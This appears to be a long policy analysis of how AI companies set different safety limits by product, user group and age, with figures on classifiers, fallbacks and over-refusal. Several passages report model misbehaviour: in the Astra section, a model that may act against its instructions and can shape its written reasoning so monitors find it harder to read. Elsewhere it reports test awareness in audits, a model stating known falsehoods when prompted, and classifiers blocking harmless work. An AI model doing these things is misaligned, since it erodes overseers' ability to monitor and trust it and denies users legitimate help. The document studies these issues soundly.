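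The reaction was quick and came from people who disagree about much else. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, thought the visible cyber and biology filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to making a model less intelligent without telling the user, and asked why the company had not used a classifier for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's may also involve building AI models.

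Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic had tried to avoid problems of this kind, but users could now see them.

Making the restriction visible did not settle whether it should exist. Willison, a software developer, thought it would be better to drop it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the company with the best model was keeping it for its own frontier research while denying it to others, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Howard's point is strong if the aim is to slow AI development, because the restriction doesn't apply to the leading company, but weaker if the aim is only to keep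 powerful models away from careless developers.

Anthropic had motives besides safety. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company mentions its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and its wish to preserve the American lead in chips. When one classifier serves commercial, national and safety purposes, outsiders can't easily judge whether the safety benefits justify its false positives.

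### Suspension and return

On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had in effect set a separate limit for one group of users, and a developer can apply such a limit only if it can identify who belongs to the group.

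The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for that increase, so its customers could not weigh it against the improved blocking.

The trade looks doubtful by Anthropic's own account. The company found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could produce everything in Amazon's report, and it classed the bypass as minor, reaching only the safety margin. (It has since proposed an industry scale for jailbreak severity.) Programmers were therefore inconvenienced to close a gap that, by this account, had given attackers nothing new. But the new classifier came out of two weeks of work with the government to bring the models back online, and a narrower response might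 have kept Fable 5 offline longer.

### Loosening the limits

Anthropic made the first large correction on August 7. It rewrote the plain-language rules the biology classifier learns from, described permitted uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mostly in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means, and expected clinicians to get more help too. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

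The 85% figure is also an average. Suppose the update removed 95% of fallbacks on everyday biology questions and none on professional research. Total biology fallbacks would drop by about 90% in a chat app where everyday questions caused 95% of them, but by less than 10% in a drug company's software where everyday questions caused 10%. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

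Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that before the update some harmless requests had stopped users' sessions mid-task. After the update, a joke was circulating that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

The cybersecurity limits changed next, with version 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will have about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to develop exploits. Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) and the scanning of compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

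A rule change and a better classifier both reduce fallbacks, but only a better classifier makes the system better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Allowing vulnerability discovery was a rule change that applied to a whole class of requests. It helps defenders, who must find a flaw before they can repair it, but also attackers, who start with the same step. Anthropic had already allowed this work on Opus 5, so the additional risk comes from how much better Fable 5.1 is at it.

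Customers had given Anthropic a commercial reason to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told the news site Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents the update as a response to these complaints. Commercial pressure is useful against over-refusal, but it works best for large groups of paying customers, since a small group, such as a few hundred virologists, has little influence on sales.

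### Verification programmes

When a request's wording doesn't show whether the sender is honest, Anthropic relies on trusted access. Its Cyber Verification Program accepts security teams, and its Life Sciences Verification Program accepts researchers. Those researchers get Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional research, while the other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay on. This is sensible, because running a safe laboratory isn't evidence that someone needs exploits.

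The programmes began later than the restrictions. At launch in June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. As of September 1, it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of American organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the newest model.

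A vetting process can be perfectly accurate and still leave a floor unmet if it admits too few honest users. Suppose 1,000 honest biologists need the full model, and the programme has admitted 200 of them and no attackers. Only 20% of the honest biologists then get the system's best answers. The others may be waiting, work in an ineligible country or have no institution to vouch for them. A developer that cites trusted access as its answer to over-refusal should therefore publish how many applicants it admits and how long they wait.

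Releasing the model with two sets of limits worked well for people outside the restricted fields. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific programming and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But for cybersecurity and protein design, the company's table lists a score for Mythos but not for Fable 5.2.

### Stored prompts and customer privacy

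The release also created a conflict between safety and privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep all prompts and answers on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when they used the models through other companies' cloud platforms. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. A hospital or a bank may have its own privacy floor, set by law or by contract, which better classifiers would not help it meet.

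Anthropic had good reasons for the rule. Some attacks are spread over many harmless-looking requests, and a company can't find the pattern if it deletes each request immediately. Stored conversations also help it identify false positives, so protecting one customer's privacy may delay fixing errors that affect another. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises limit misuse of the data, but they don't help a customer whose rules forbid handing it over.

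Anthropic developed the proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring runs on it, and the customer's staff carry out any human review by default. Anthropic says this is as private as storing nothing. Past requests can still be examined, but Anthropic no longer has to hold them, as it did under the original rule.

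It does depend on the customer to investigate its own employees. That should work when someone has stolen a bank's account, but less well when a firm's managers are the problem.

The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so in September the company let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until it was. It kept that exception for version 5.2 in November. Anthropic has put these customers' privacy ahead of analyzing past requests, and it has to rely more on real-time classifiers. It presumably considers established businesses less likely to be attackers, which would make this another safety floor set by context.

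### Which model took the test?

Independent testers faced a new problem because a score for "Fable 5" might include answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how they dealt with this. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. On the API, they had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 attempt the task.

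The result could depend on that choice. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

About 40% of the correct answers on GPQA Diamond came from Opus 4.8. With those removed, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The overall index hardly moved, because a large loss in one subject has little effect on a broad average. The same is true of the "less than 5% of sessions" figure.

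On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards flagged about 35% of tasks, sometimes after Fable 5 had begun. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that gap may exist because the flagged tasks were harder, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the fallback lowered the pass rate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day rule would have exposed its private questions.

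The Batch's conclusion that direct measurement of Fable 5 had become impossible is too pessimistic. A score without classifiers does describe a product the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. But testers can report the fallback rate, the scores with and without fallback, and the date, as Vals AI partly did. A buyer would learn more from those figures than from a single number. Testers still can't attribute the whole difference between a June score and a September score to the model.

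### OpenAI's version of the same arrangement

OpenAI had started to give vetted users different limits before Fable 5 existed. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published in February with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes stronger basic safeguards for everyone and a pilot scheme for defenders. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before admitting it, and concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another scheme for government partners and vetted developers who build defences against biological threats.

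GPT-6 Astra put more strain on these arrangements. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. By the beginning of September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached this level, the first of its models to do so.

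The limits on the released model resemble those a competitor set on Fable 5.1 within days of OpenAI's. Both draw the line roughly between finding a flaw and exploiting it. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users can have the OpenAI model review code for security but can't have it create exploits. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

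OpenAI and Anthropic treat a flagged request differently. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a false alarm may slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the system may ask the user to review the flagged action, while on the API the task stops. Anthropic's apps continue with a weaker model, which is better for someone asking a single question. But switching models doesn't help when an action may be unauthorised, and asking the user is the better response in that case.

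Stopping is disruptive for agents because false alarms add up over a long task. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a 500-step task would have a 39% chance of at least one. A developer that sets its floor per request could easily meet it and still interrupt about two in five tasks of that length. Developers should therefore set the floor for agents in terms of completed tasks.

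Some of Astra's safeguards also address the danger that the model itself will act against its instructions, which trusted access can't reduce. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra has tools for signs of this, which takes significant computing power. Vetting can establish that a user is probably honest, but not whether the model will exceed the authority that the user gave it. A trusted security firm needs this monitoring as much as anyone, and perhaps more, because it works with the model's most dangerous skills. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which makes monitoring harder because that reasoning is one of the things monitors read.

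The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test for which OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, the safeguards planned for customers were adequate, but the company's own testers were working without them. A developer that sets different limits for different users has to include its own staff and test systems among those users, with isolation or monitoring strong enough to replace any safeguards it switches off.

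## How much safer is the consumer app than the same model through the API?

A model's limits can also differ between the products and channels through which people reach it, even when nobody vets the users. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 94% of the time with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, claude.ai, and 60% of the time through the API with no system prompt. On single harmful requests, the app did better by about five percentage points, but it also refused slightly more harmless requests.

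The figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. They describe the version before the current one, which the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### One model, tested twice

Anthropic ran both tests with its classifiers and later monitoring off, so the gap between the scores measures only the effect of the app's system prompt, which was a near-final version. In an account of its work on user wellbeing, Anthropic says it tests conversations about suicide without the prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

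Some tests consist of single requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. To catch more kinds of failure, Anthropic grades answers to the harmful requests strictly. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Many answers like this counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A matching set of sensitive but harmless requests measures over-refusal.

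For the long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe an invented user, including the user's aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own rubric for judging this, so scores of 84% on child safety and 60% on suicide don't mean that the model is better at child safety.

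The test is demanding because "throughout" requires every reply in a conversation to be appropriate. If a conversation has ten replies and each independently has a 95% chance of being appropriate, the whole conversation passes about 60% of the time. To pass 94% of the time, each reply would need about a 99.4% chance of being appropriate.

Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on single messages about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt. At that rate, ten independent replies would all be appropriate about 93% of the time, far more than the 60% that Anthropic measured. The two tests have different standards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that long conversations make the model worse as well as giving it more chances to fail. Anthropic's reviewers saw this in conversations where the model helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

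### What the system prompt changed

| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
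| Harmless responses to single risky requests about disordered eating | 95.69% (± 0.96) | 99.43% (± 0.36) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about elections | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The floors in the first example were 99% on harmful requests and 98% on harmless ones. Fable 5.1 meets both in the app but misses the harmful-request floor on the API. The system prompt cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a reduction of about 91%, and added about one refusal per 300 harmless requests. A page of instructions is therefore enough for the app to meet both floors, without retraining the model or adding a classifier.

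The suicide figures are less precise. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, a 14-point margin around a 60% score implies a test of about 50 conversations. About 30 would have passed on the API and 47 in the app. The 34-point gap then has a margin of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 49 points.

Even those margins may be too narrow. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each scenario. If it built the suicide test the same way, the 50 conversations would come from only five scenarios, and the ten conversations with each invented person would tend to pass or fail together.

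The better reason to believe in the gap is that four models show it.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm, API | Suicide and self-harm, app | Reduction in harmful answers to single requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 100% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% | 91% |

In each of the first two columns, the models' differences are mostly within the margins of error, while the difference between the columns is large for every model. For these conversations, a user's safety depends more on whether they use the app or the API than on which recent Claude model answers. The last column varies more. Opus 5 still gave harmful answers to 1.46% of harmful requests in the app, so it would miss the 99% floor there too.

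The prompt can also hide a change in the model from a company that checks only its app. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.06% to 5.33% on the API but stayed just under half a percent in the app. Most of the two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. In July, Anthropic had noticed that Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable when it tried to reduce harm. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, again mainly because of requests about drugs.

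The prompt made no measurable difference on elections. It probably helps most where the model has a known weakness and the prompt gives a specific instruction about it, as with self-harm.

The comparison also needs caution because models can recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses separate audits in which Anthropic examined the models' internal activity. The readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of the audits of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and in 43% of those of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has said little about how this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction. If a conversation without a system prompt looks more like a test than one with the full claude.ai prompt, the awareness could widen or narrow the measured gap.

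In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses in similar conversations, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Anthropic's system prompt cut failed suicide conversations from 40% to 6%, a reduction of 85%. The effects are similar in size, but the tests are too different to show which method works better. However, an improvement in the model's weights remains when a developer leaves out the system prompt.

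### Why a prompt can do what a filter can't

The system prompt raised the suicide score by 34 points, even though, like a filter, it is outside the model's weights. It acts before the model answers, so the model itself produces the better reply. Fable 5.1 must already have been able to handle most of these conversations well, but without the prompt it often didn't.

For example, Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. These answers also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people for support, but Anthropic considered the validation undesirable in any context. Before launch, the company added lines to the app's prompt that steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. This partly fixed the problem. Retraining would have taken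 longer and could have changed other behaviour.

A prompt can also correct outdated information. The claude.ai prompt includes an instruction to refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because an older helpline has closed. A developer who doesn't include such an instruction has to rely on what the model learned in training, and the training data may include many web pages that still list the closed helpline.

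The app's system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a model that relaxes its own limits in a long conversation may also drift from its instructions. A classifier can still block an answer, however persuasive the user has been. Anthropic found that academic or historical framings worked somewhat better on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor, and that the app's prompt only partly corrected this. A system prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a classifier against a determined attacker. It is better suited to someone in distress, who usually isn't trying to defeat the safeguards.

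Anthropic reports that the safeguards it normally applies to API traffic also reduced some of the model's failures, including in conversations about biological weapons and violent extremism, though it gives no figures. In child safety tests, classifiers built to stop cyberattacks reduced the number of answers that gave technical help with abusive systems. These results don't show that the production safeguards close the gap on suicide, where the failure may be a sympathetic sentence that no weapons or hacking classifier would flag.

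### Where the failures occur

Suppose that 80% of all conversations about suicide and self-harm with Fable 5.1 take place in the app and 20% through the API, and that the API developers add nothing. Out of every 100 conversations:

| Surface | Conversations | Appropriate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 80 | 75.2 | 4.8 | 37.5% |
| API | 20 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 62.5% |
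| Both | 100 | 87.2 | 12.8 | 100% |

The average score is about 87%, so the model would pass if the developer had set a floor of 85% for the average, even though its API score is 25 points below that floor. The API has a fifth of the conversations but about 63% of the failures, with a range of about 52% to 69% given the margin of error on the API score.

A company has to base the split between the app and the API on conversations about suicide, not on overall traffic. A large part of API use may be programming or document processing, in which hardly anyone mentions suicide. But one popular companion app built on the API could push the API's share of these conversations well above its share of total traffic. With scores of 94% for the app and 60% for the API, the API would produce about 26% of the failures if it carried only 5% of these conversations, and more than half if it carried more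 than about 13%.

The example also shows where more work would help. Making the app perfect would prevent 4.8 failures per 100 conversations. Giving every API product instructions as effective as the app's would prevent 6.8. If q is the share of API conversations in products with such instructions, the API score is

60% + 34% × q.

If q were one half, the API would score 77% and the two surfaces together about 91%. A provider can estimate q without surveying its customers, because each request it processes includes the system prompt. It could sample API traffic and count how many system prompts include directions on self-harm, as far as its privacy terms with customers allow.

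### What developers can change

A developer building on the API can do more than copy the app's instructions. Anthropic's constitution, a public document that describes how Claude should behave and is used in training, combines a few fixed limits with many more defaults. Developers can change the defaults within Anthropic's usage policies. A fiction app can ask for violent scenes that Claude might otherwise tone down, and a bank can restrict Claude to questions about banking. A developer can also let users change some defaults, but can't give them more freedom than the developer has.

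Developers can't use the system prompt to remove some protections for users. Claude is always supposed to direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, and to admit being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Under the constitution, Claude should also examine an instruction that loosens its behaviour more carefully than one that tightens it, because too little caution may put a user in danger, whereas too much may deprive them of a useful answer.

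OpenAI's Model Spec follows a similar order. OpenAI sets boundaries that nobody else can change, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Within those boundaries, developers give instructions, and users can adjust whatever the developer leaves open. For example, a debate-practice app could have the model argue only one side, although the model normally tries to present an issue fairly.

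In the first section's notation, the developer chooses part of s_c, the set of safeguards in its own context. The provider can test the model and its own app before launch, but it can't test thousands of system prompts that developers haven't written yet, so it needs some floors that hold for any permitted prompt. The fixed limits are meant to provide these, while the defaults apply only until a developer changes them.

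A model may not reliably keep to the fixed limits, because it still has to learn them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than the model before it. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. An API product could therefore score below the 60% measured without a system prompt, for example if its developer writes a prompt for a flattering companion or a relentless salesperson.

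### Should the API be looser?

One argument for a looser API is that some professionals need information the app withholds. For a charity that runs a needle exchange, an answer that refuses to give a dose but explains how to inject more safely could be close to ideal, though it failed Anthropic's test. Child protection workers have to learn how abusers gain a child's trust. Fable 5.1 sometimes explained this in too much detail when the user gave an academic or protective reason. Anthropic decided that these explanations would not meaningfully help abusers because the same information is in the protective literature. Using one strict prompt everywhere would make the model worse for both groups.

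The refusal figures make this drawback look smaller than it is. Refusals of harmless requests rise only from 0% to 0.34% in the app, but a response counts as a refusal only if the model declines to engage. A nurse who asks a precise question and gets a general answer with a helpline number would not be counted. To estimate the drawback, a developer would have to ask professionals to compare the usefulness of answers with and without the app's prompt, as OpenAI did with helpfulness when it tested safe completions.

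A second argument is that developers often know their users better than the provider does. A hospital can limit its product to logged-in staff, and it knows which wards they work on. But the model can't use this knowledge unless the developer passes it on, so if the hospital leaves the system prompt blank, the model has no more information about a nurse than about an anonymous teenager.

When there is no system prompt, the constitution tells Claude to assume that it is probably being reached through the API and to act as a good general collaborator for that audience, which is likely to be mainly developers. This favours a looser response, so some of the gap between the consumer app and the API may be intentional. The assumption is reasonable when a programmer is trying out the model, but it fails when a company connects the model to a public chat window without adding a system prompt.

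That company is the main counterargument. Many developers will write a system prompt, but it may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a small firm that builds an algebra tutor might write a prompt that explains how to set out equations and tells the model to be encouraging. Suppose an adult student (products for minors have additional rules) writes that he has failed his exam again and sees no point in going on. The prompt has none of the lines that helped in the app, so the model's behaviour is probably closer to the 60% result than to the 94% one, and the instruction to be encouraging might help or do harm. Anthropic did not test this prompt or anything like it.

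A small firm would also struggle to write the missing lines itself. Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations, recognised the problem with validating self-harm, and changed the app's prompt before launch. An API developer would have had to find the same problem alone, and then repeat the work with each new model. A prompt written for Fable 5 in June would not have contained the lines that Anthropic added for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safeguards for child safety and for users in distress, but this has the least effect on developers who have never thought about these risks.

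Anthropic publishes the claude.ai system prompt, so the algebra firm could copy the passages on self-harm and eating disorders rather than write its own, which would be harder. The passages would probably help, but the improvement was measured with the complete prompt in Anthropic's app. They could have less effect in the middle of a long prompt about algebra, or conflict with an instruction to stay on topic.

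The provider could instead add a short set of tested instructions on suicide and self-harm to every API conversation by default, and let developers with a good reason switch them off. The algebra tutor would then be protected without its developer doing anything. A service that trains crisis volunteers and needs the model to play a distressed caller would have to make one deliberate change. The instructions would use some computation on every request and occasionally make the model too cautious. On single harmless messages about suicide and self-harm, the full app prompt raised the refusal rate from 0% to 0.45%.

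This default makes sense for suicide because few legitimate products need a model that validates self-harm. It makes less sense for drugs, where some useful advice fails the strict grading and health services have good reasons to want detailed answers. A provider could therefore keep the API looser on drugs but leave the suicide protections on unless developers opt out. To check that the new default works, the provider would need to test the model with no system prompt, with its own, and with a sample of ordinary developers' prompts, including ones for tutors, companions and customer service.

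## Can minors have their own floors when their age is uncertain?

A provider knows whether a request came through its app or its API, but it usually has to guess the user's age. It can still set separate floors for minors. How well those floors protect minors depends on how many minors the system mistakes for adults and on what the adult rules allow. If the adult rules allow something that would seriously harm a child, mistaking one minor in ten for an adult is enough to breach the floor, however safe the version for teenagers is.

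### Freedom, protection and privacy

OpenAI's chief executive set out three conflicting principles in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, September 2025): adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they like within very broad limits, teenagers need significant protection, and what people tell an AI deserves the kind of confidentiality they have with a doctor or a lawyer. In his examples, ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks it to and help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but it should do neither for a teenager.

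A forty-year-old novelist and a fifteen-year-old can ask for that story in the same words. As with the antibody question from 1,000 senders, a model can't tell them apart from the text alone, so any single rule is wrong for one of them.

A company could satisfy any two of Altman's principles by giving up the third. Applying adult rules to everyone would leave adults free and require no identification, but teenagers would get the adult product. Applying teenage rules to everyone would protect teenagers and preserve privacy, but restrict adults. Checking everyone's passport would let the company apply the right rules to each user, but it would then know who they all were. Altman chose a mixture in which OpenAI estimates each user's age, applies the teenage rules when in doubt, and asks for identification in some cases or countries. He called the identification requirement a privacy compromise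 for adults but a worthwhile one.

### How OpenAI sorts its users

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Under the principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and be open about what they can expect from it. It should neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay, drugs, dieting, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Age matters for such requests because secrecy may be part of the danger for a thirteen-year-old, while an adult may have good reasons to hide an illness from their parents.

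OpenAI then had to identify which users were teenagers. Some give their real age when they sign up. For everyone else, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from the age of the account, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics of conversation as another possible signal. When the system isn't confident, the account gets the teenage rules. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle.

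An adult given the teenage rules can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops estimating that account's age. This spares adults a second check, but a minor who passes, perhaps by using an older brother's face, keeps the adult rules permanently. In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly given the teenage rules would always have a quick way to correct the mistake, but its help page says that the check's availability varies by account. Adults who lose the adult version because of an updated age estimate can verify at any time.

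*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how OpenAI combined these rules with new features in August 2026. ChatGPT should refuse a sixteen-year-old who asks for a flirtatious scene. The updated rules also forbid the model from using romantic language, implying that it has feelings, or engaging in first-person violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. If the same teenager asks for the answers to an algebra assignment, ChatGPT suggests Study mode, which guides students with questions and hints. Parents who link their account to the teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may alert them to signs of a crisis, so teenagers give up some privacy as well as some freedom. Altman went further in 2025, writing that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

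For minors, OpenAI has in effect raised the floor on withholding harmful content and lowered the floor on answering harmless requests. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced narrower answers about weapons and security systems for accounts it classifies as teenagers', even in conversations that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). A pupil writing about the First World War may therefore get a less detailed answer than an adult would.

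The announcement came a day after OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute limits unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The new weapons rules show that OpenAI still treats teenagers separately.

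### What the predictor's mistakes do

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Then 10,000 minors get the adult rules and 45,000 adults get the teenage ones. A third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults.

The company can move the threshold at which the predictor flags an account. If the predictor's scores for minors and for adults follow bell curves of equal width, the choices look like this:

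| Minors caught | Minors given adult rules | Adults flagged | Adults given teenage rules | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 1.9% | about 17,000 | 17% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 33% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 10% | 90,000 | 49% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 27% | about 247,000 | 71% |

Each further step restricts more adults for each additional minor it protects. Going from 90% to 95% protects another 5,000 minors and restricts another 45,000 adults, or nine adults for each minor. Going from 95% to 99% restricts about 39 adults for each extra minor. Restricting nine adults to protect one minor may be reasonable if the adults lose only gory stories, but may not be if they lose frank answers about drugs or sex that bear on their health. OpenAI's promise to choose the teenage rules when in doubt moves it down the table, but how far depends on how much doubt triggers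 those rules.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI's system at times misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults. It also says that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would apply the adult rules to about 12 million of them. The 12% figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

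The 12% figure isn't enough to judge the predictor without the share of adults it flags as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teenage version and objected to giving up privacy to get out of it, but the share of adults affected can't be calculated from complaints.

The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults also depends on the mix of users. With the original threshold, adults would own about 73% of flagged accounts in a workplace product where 2% of users are minors, but under 4% in a homework app where 60% are minors. A company with both products could reasonably flag accounts more readily in the homework app.

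Even when adults mistaken for minors can prove their age, they still have to choose between giving up some privacy and staying under the teenage rules. Suppose 30,000 of the 45,000 misclassified adults verify their age and get the adult rules, while the other 15,000 don't. If 2% of the 90,000 flagged minors also pass the check, another 1,800 minors get the adult rules, for a total of 11,800.

### A floor for teenagers, or only for the teenage version?

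A company may be tempted to test the teenage version, find that it meets the floor, and stop there. But some minors never see that version. If a is the share of minors whom the system recognises, and b_teen and b_adult are the scores that the two versions get on minors' requests, the score that minors actually experience is

a × b_teen + (1 − a) × b_adult.

Suppose a floor requires declining 99% of minors' requests for sexual roleplay. The teenage version declines 99.5% of those it receives, and the adult version, which permits such roleplay, declines 20%. If the age predictor recognises 90% of minors, the overall score is about 91.6%, which is below the floor even though the teenage version passes on its own. A perfect teenage version would raise the score only to 92%. To reach 99% without changing either version, the predictor would have to recognise about 99.4% of minors, which on the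 bell-curve assumption means giving the teenage rules to about a third of all adults.

The same imperfect predictor could be good enough for conversations about self-harm. Suppose the teenage version again scores 99.5% on minors' requests, and the adult version scores 95% because it is already careful with everyone. A minor mistaken for an adult is then only slightly worse off, and the overall score is 99.05%, which meets the floor.

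Adults have a floor too, and meeting it can require moving the threshold the other way. Suppose the adult version answers 99% of adults' harmless requests, the teenage version answers only 80% of them, and the adult floor is 98%. With 5% of adults flagged, the score for all adults is 98.05%, which just passes. With 10% flagged, it is 97.1%, which fails. The company could therefore find that no threshold meets both groups' floors, in which case separate floors would not resolve the conflict as intended.

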